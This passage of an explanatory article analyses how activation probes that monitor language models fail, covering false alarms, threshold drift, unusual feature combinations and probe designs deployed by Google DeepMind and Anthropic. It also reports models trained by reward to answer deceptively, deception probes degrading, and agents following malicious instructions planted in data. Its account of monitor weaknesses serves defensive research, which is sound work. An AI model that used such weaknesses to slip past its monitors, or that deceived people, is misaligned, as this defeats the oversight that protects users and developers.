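to the input of latent j in a later layer, where dᵢ is the direction that latent i writes and uⱼ is the vector that latent j reads with. The second factor depends only on the weights, so an observer can list every connection without running the network.

Superposition fills this list with connections that serve no purpose. Suppose all these vectors have length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, and a latent could receive input from a million earlier ones. Even if none of these connections is useful, chance overlaps give them a typical strength of 0.016, and about 1,400 exceed 0.05 in magnitude. A useful connection of strength 0.05 would not stand out from them. Anthropic discussed such connections in 2025 as "interference weights".

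The network can tolerate these chance connections because few features are present at once. When twenty random latents are active at value 1, their combined effect on an unrelated later latent is typically only 0.07, well below a cut-off of 1/2. An observer can therefore filter out many chance connections by measuring each connection's contribution on real text instead of ranking connections by weight alone. But connections that contribute little on ordinary text can still matter on unusual inputs. About 700 of the 1,400 strong chance connections are positive, and if any ten of their source latents were active together at value 1, they would push the later latent past the cut-off.

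## What do the limits mean for monitoring a network through its activations?

Monitoring is easier than listing all of a network's features because the observer chooses one property in advance, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. The observer collects activation vectors from texts with and without the property, fits a probe to tell them apart and chooses a threshold. Any reading above the threshold raises an alarm, which can block the model's answer or send the text to a slower, more accurate check. The model computes the activation vectors anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. But other features interfere with the probe's readings, and some alarms will be false.

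### From interference to false alarms

Suppose the property is a single feature of strength 1, and the probe uses that feature's own direction. When the feature is absent, k others of strength 1 in random directions still cause interference of typical size √(k/d), as in sums of random codes. A threshold at 1/2, half the signal, gives these rates for d = 4,096:

| Features present, k | Typical interference | False alarms per million readings |
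|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 | fewer than 1 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 690 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 12,000 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 55,000 |

With 20 features present, the threshold is seven times the typical interference, and the chance of a false alarm is below one in a trillion. With 200 features, the chance of a false alarm is about 1.2%. The probe misses the feature about as often, because interference of −1/2 lowers a reading of 1 to the threshold.

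This estimate does not depend on the total number of features, m, because the monitor checks only one of them. Keeping false alarms to one per million takes about 90 dimensions per active feature, so 4,096 dimensions allow about 45 features to be active at once. Real probes can do better, because fitting can turn them away from directions that often interfere, but they can do worse if related features overlap.

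Many language models rescale each activation vector to a fixed length before a layer uses it. Vompa points out that this scales the signal and the interference equally, so it does not affect whether some threshold could separate them. But it can make a threshold chosen beforehand stop working. A sum of k nearly perpendicular unit vectors has length about √k, so going from 20 features to 200 shrinks each feature's share of the rescaled vector by a factor of 3.2. A target that used to give a reading of 1 now gives about 0.32, and a threshold of 1/2 misses it more than 99% of the time.

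### Rare targets and weak signals

Suppose one reading in 10,000 contains the target, and 200 features are present. Among a million readings, the monitor catches 99 of the 100 targets and raises about 12,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. Raising the threshold to 0.8 cuts the false alarms to about 150, but the monitor then catches only 82 targets.

A weak signal makes the threshold harder to choose. If the target has strength 0.5, a threshold of 0.25 catches 87 of the 100 targets but raises 129,000 false alarms, about 1,500 for each target caught. Keeping the threshold at 0.8 limits false alarms to 150 but catches only 9 targets.

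### Combining readings from many tokens

A text gives one reading per token, and averaging the readings reduces the interference. If the errors are independent, averaging four readings halves the typical interference, which lowers the rate from 12,000 false alarms per million to 3. But in a French text about dogs, the features for French and for dogs are active throughout, so they interfere at every token. If the errors at any two tokens have a correlation of one half, averaging can't reduce their variance by more than half, so the rate stays above 680 per million however long the text is.

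Averaging also dilutes a target that appears in only a few tokens. Using the highest reading avoids the dilution but gives every token a chance to raise a false alarm. If each token has a 1.2% false-alarm rate and the readings are independent, about 70% of harmless 100-token texts will trigger an alarm. Without independence, we know only that the false-alarm rate for n readings lies between the rate for one reading and n times that rate (Gao, 2026, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*).

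Google DeepMind ran into both problems when it built probes to detect requests for cyberattacks from the activations of its Gemini 2.5 Flash model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens. Except for the last probe in the table, they trained the probes only on shorter prompts.

| Probe | How it combines tokens | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
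|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear | Highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | Average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, 20 parts | Sum of each part's highest reading | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling attention | Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | Average with learned weights | 1.3% | 1.2% |

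The rolling probe works well because ten tokens are enough to smooth out isolated errors but too few to dilute a short request much.

### Good ranking can hide poor alarms

Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the chance that a random text with the property gets a higher reading than a random text without it. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. In the estimate with 200 features present, AUROC is 0.9993, yet fewer than 1% of alarms are real when one reading in 10,000 contains the target.

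Gao found a similar gap in a real system. The probe was meant to predict whether a software agent would follow a malicious instruction in data it had just read, and the agent attempted each case ten times. The probe's AUROC was 0.922. At a threshold intended to raise false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt was unsafe. Thresholds intended for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% in two versions of the monitor. Gao had required at least 40 unsafe cases in advance, so by his own standard the test was too small to establish how well the monitor works.

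Setting a threshold reliably takes many harmless examples. If the threshold is the highest of n independent harmless readings, the true false-alarm rate exceeds α with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. It therefore takes 59 readings to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%. At the same confidence, a maximum rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 readings, and one in a million takes about 3 million.

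Even a good threshold may need resetting after the model is updated. If an update raises every reading by 0.1, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but in the estimate with 200 features, false alarms triple to 35,000 per million. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that real updates also changed the false-alarm rate while barely changing AUROC. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

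### A failed probe does not show that a feature is absent

Probes for deception have scored very well in some tests and very poorly in others. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on a model's activations under contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that these probes reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.999 on strategic deception that was not in their training data. The same paper cites later work in which the average score across four models fell to 0.376 outside the probes' original domain, after reinforcement learning (training by reward) that had not targeted the probes. A score below 0.5 means that a probe ranks examples backwards more often than correctly.

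The paper's experiment indicates that such models still represent the truth. Truth probes fitted only on contexts where the model answered as instructed scored near zero on deceptive ones. Probes fitted on both kinds of context scored 1.000 at the same layer, even for a model that had learned through reward to answer falsely. In honest contexts, the true answer is also the one the model is about to give, so a probe fitted there may detect either. If it detects the model's answer, it will rank false answers above true ones when the model is deceptive.

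A linear probe can also fail because the property it is meant to detect is not a linear function of the activations. Suppose a layer stores features A and B along separate directions, and the probe must detect when exactly one of them is present. For any linear probe, the readings for "A only" and "B only" have the same sum as the readings for "neither" and "both", so the first two cannot both be above a threshold while the other two are below it. A small nonlinear probe can separate these cases.

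Some properties may take several directions to detect. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that a single direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61–0.80 for deception, while probes with five or more dimensions detected it consistently. Before concluding that a feature is absent, an observer should therefore at least refit the probe on more varied examples and try a nonlinear readout.

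### A successful probe does not show that the network uses the feature

A probe can read the ANDs of a random network's inputs from its activations, so a probe can succeed on a property that no later layer uses. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, where a successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom. A claim near the top requires changing the feature and measuring how the network's behaviour changes, as Engels and colleagues did when they replaced the circular representation of weekdays.

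A successful probe does not reveal a hidden intention either. Gao notes that if the observer can see the whole input, the activation vector contains no information beyond what is in that input, because the network computes the vector from it. In principle, a sufficiently powerful classifier could detect the same property from the text alone. The probe's practical advantage is that the network has already done much of the computation.

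An alarm can still be useful if the network does not use the feature the probe detects, as long as that feature and the property occur together. But the probe may have picked up something that accompanied the property only in the training examples. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that their data could cause this problem. Their harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, and a probe could tell them apart by differences in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets.

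Kumar tested for this kind of error in probes for deception. The probes scored at least 0.998 on ordinary text, but their scores fell sharply when the writing style changed. Probes trained on examples in varied styles averaged 0.979–0.983, even on styles they had not been trained on. The original probes had evidently relied partly on style.

### Accuracy on typical inputs says little about unusual combinations

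With 20 features present, the estimated false-alarm rate was below one in a trillion. But there are 4 × 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20 features from a million, and roughly 10⁸⁹ of them still cause a false alarm.

Training a linear probe on more examples cannot eliminate every combination of other features that pushes its reading across the threshold. If those features' directions are spread evenly through a space of d dimensions, their squared overlaps with any linear probe average at least 1/d. In 4,096 dimensions, some combination of a few dozen features will therefore push the reading across the threshold. Such combinations may or may not occur in real texts.

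A more ordinary problem arises when features that usually occur together occur separately. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", where the features that usually accompany Christmas are missing. Suppose four such features each overlap with the target by 0.3. The usual reading is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and someone who tunes the threshold on typical texts might set it at 1.1. The monitor would miss the target when it occurs alone, because the reading is only 1, and raise a false alarm when the other four features occur without it, because the reading is 1.2.

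Harmless questions about computer security are a practical test because they share many features with attacks. The rolling attention probe of Kramár and colleagues flagged 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 6.7% of harmless security questions and 11.5% of harmless conversations about security. The last figure is imprecise, since the reported percentages suggest that the test contained only 61 conversations. Still, the rate on ordinary prompts would have underestimated the rate on harmless security prompts.

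### Plain probes against sparse autoencoder probes

A probe that uses only a few latents of a sparse autoencoder might generalise better, because each latent should correspond to a meaningful concept and there are fewer accidental patterns to pick up. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They picked the method that did best on validation data, first from five ordinary methods for fitting a probe, and then from those five plus probes based on latents.

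When training data was plentiful, the practitioner picked the latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The latents also did not improve overall performance when there were few training examples or when the numbers of positive and negative examples were very unequal. In direct comparisons, plain probes did better when some training labels were wrong, and often did better when the test inputs differed from the training data.

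Smith and colleagues reached the same result for harmful requests, using 4,046 training examples and 3,850 test examples from other sources. A plain linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. A single autoencoder latent could not fit the training examples. About 20 latents could, but they did clearly worse on the new sources, and training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A plain probe fitted to the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse on the new sources, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost relevant information. This is plausible because Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders missed many features in artificial data.

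The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that these experiments do not test how well an autoencoder separates a network's features. Even a perfect set of latents might not give better probes, because classifiers that use only a few concepts need not generalise better. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the gap itself was a bad sign, because it meant either that harmful intent is not a basic concept for the model or that the autoencoder failed to find it. The dispute makes little difference to the choice of monitor, because the plain probe was simpler and more accurate.

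### Probes in deployed systems

Two companies have built monitors in which a probe screens everything and a language model checks only part of it. Google DeepMind set its thresholds by giving false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks. The rolling attention probe had a weighted error of 2.6% on the test data, and using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier gave 2.0%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Sending the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe readings to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, although the margins of error overlap. Kramár and colleagues report that these findings informed the probes now running in Gemini.

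*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that looks for conversations that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its linear probe reads the activations of all layers at once. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one stray reading would not flag a whole conversation. In use, the probe keeps a moving average instead.

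For a month from December 2025, the system ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on its results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, that is 55,000 sent on and 500 flagged, so the second classifier dismissed about 99% of what it received. The paper gives the 0.05% as a share of all queries, while Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Both can be right if nearly all the flagged queries were harmless, which would be unsurprising given how rare harmful queries are.

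The final score is a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's predictions agreed less with those of a separate language-model classifier than two such classifiers' predictions agreed with each other. Averaging therefore cancels more of the errors, as it does across tokens whose errors are independent. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1% to the computation. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so screening with little computation still depends on the second stage.

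### Is capacity or training data to blame?

A monitor can fail because too many features share the layer, or because its training examples produced an inaccurate direction. We can extend the earlier estimate to compare these causes. Suppose the probe is the average activation vector of n texts with the target, minus the average of a very large number of texts without it. Each positive example contains the target's direction plus k others that vary from text to text, so averaging leaves a random error of length √(k/n). After scaling the probe to length 1, the signal is smaller by a factor of √(1 + k/n), while the interference stays the same. The table shows false alarms per million readings for d = 4,096, with the threshold at half the reduced signal.

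| Positive training examples, n | 20 features present | 200 features present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59,000 | 440,000 |
| 10 | 18 | 310,000 |
| 100 | fewer than 1 | 96,000 |
| 1,000 | fewer than 1 | 19,000 |
| No limit | fewer than 1 | 12,000 |

The errors in the last row are due to capacity, and any errors beyond that level are due to a shortage of examples. The shortage accounts for most of the errors until there are several times as many positive examples as features present.

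Negative examples help too. With 20 features present and five positive examples, the estimate gives 8,500 false alarms per million with five negative examples and 690 with unlimited negative ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) reports a similar benefit in real models. With one to ten positive examples, adding hundreds or thousands of negative ones raised the average AUROC of the best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonest answers. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain nearly disappeared. Doubling the number of positive examples with ones written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but increasing the number tenfold or twentyfold this way made the probes worse.

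The strongest evidence that the training data was at fault is that some failures disappeared when researchers changed only the training examples. Training on long prompts cut the attention probe's misses from 87.9% to 1.3%, training on varied styles restored Kumar's probes, and training on mixed contexts restored the probes for truth. The activations came from the same models throughout, so the information was present and a probe of the same general kind could read it. For long prompts, however, the rolling attention probe did almost as well without any long training examples, and training on them cost 22 times as much.

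The evidence for capacity is less direct. Cunningham and colleagues found that using more than about a quarter of their training data did not improve the probe, but reading more layers did. In a model with 46 layers of 4,096 dimensions, a probe that reads every layer gets about 188,000 numbers instead of 4,096. Interference theory predicts an improvement if the errors in different layers are partly independent, but the improvement may also come from the layers representing different things.

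*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that one general probe for deception improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. Interference may prevent a single direction from detecting every type. But "deception" may also cover several properties. The choice of training instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, which again suggests that the data is responsible.

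Training data therefore explains the documented failures better than capacity does. But none of these experiments measured how many features were present when a probe failed, so interference could still have caused the remaining errors. To test this, researchers could train a linear probe on many examples of the inputs it gets wrong. If it still failed while a nonlinear probe succeeded on the same activations, the problem would be that a linear probe can't read the feature reliably, rather than a lack of examples. Checking whether errors increase with the number of features present would then show whether interference was responsible.
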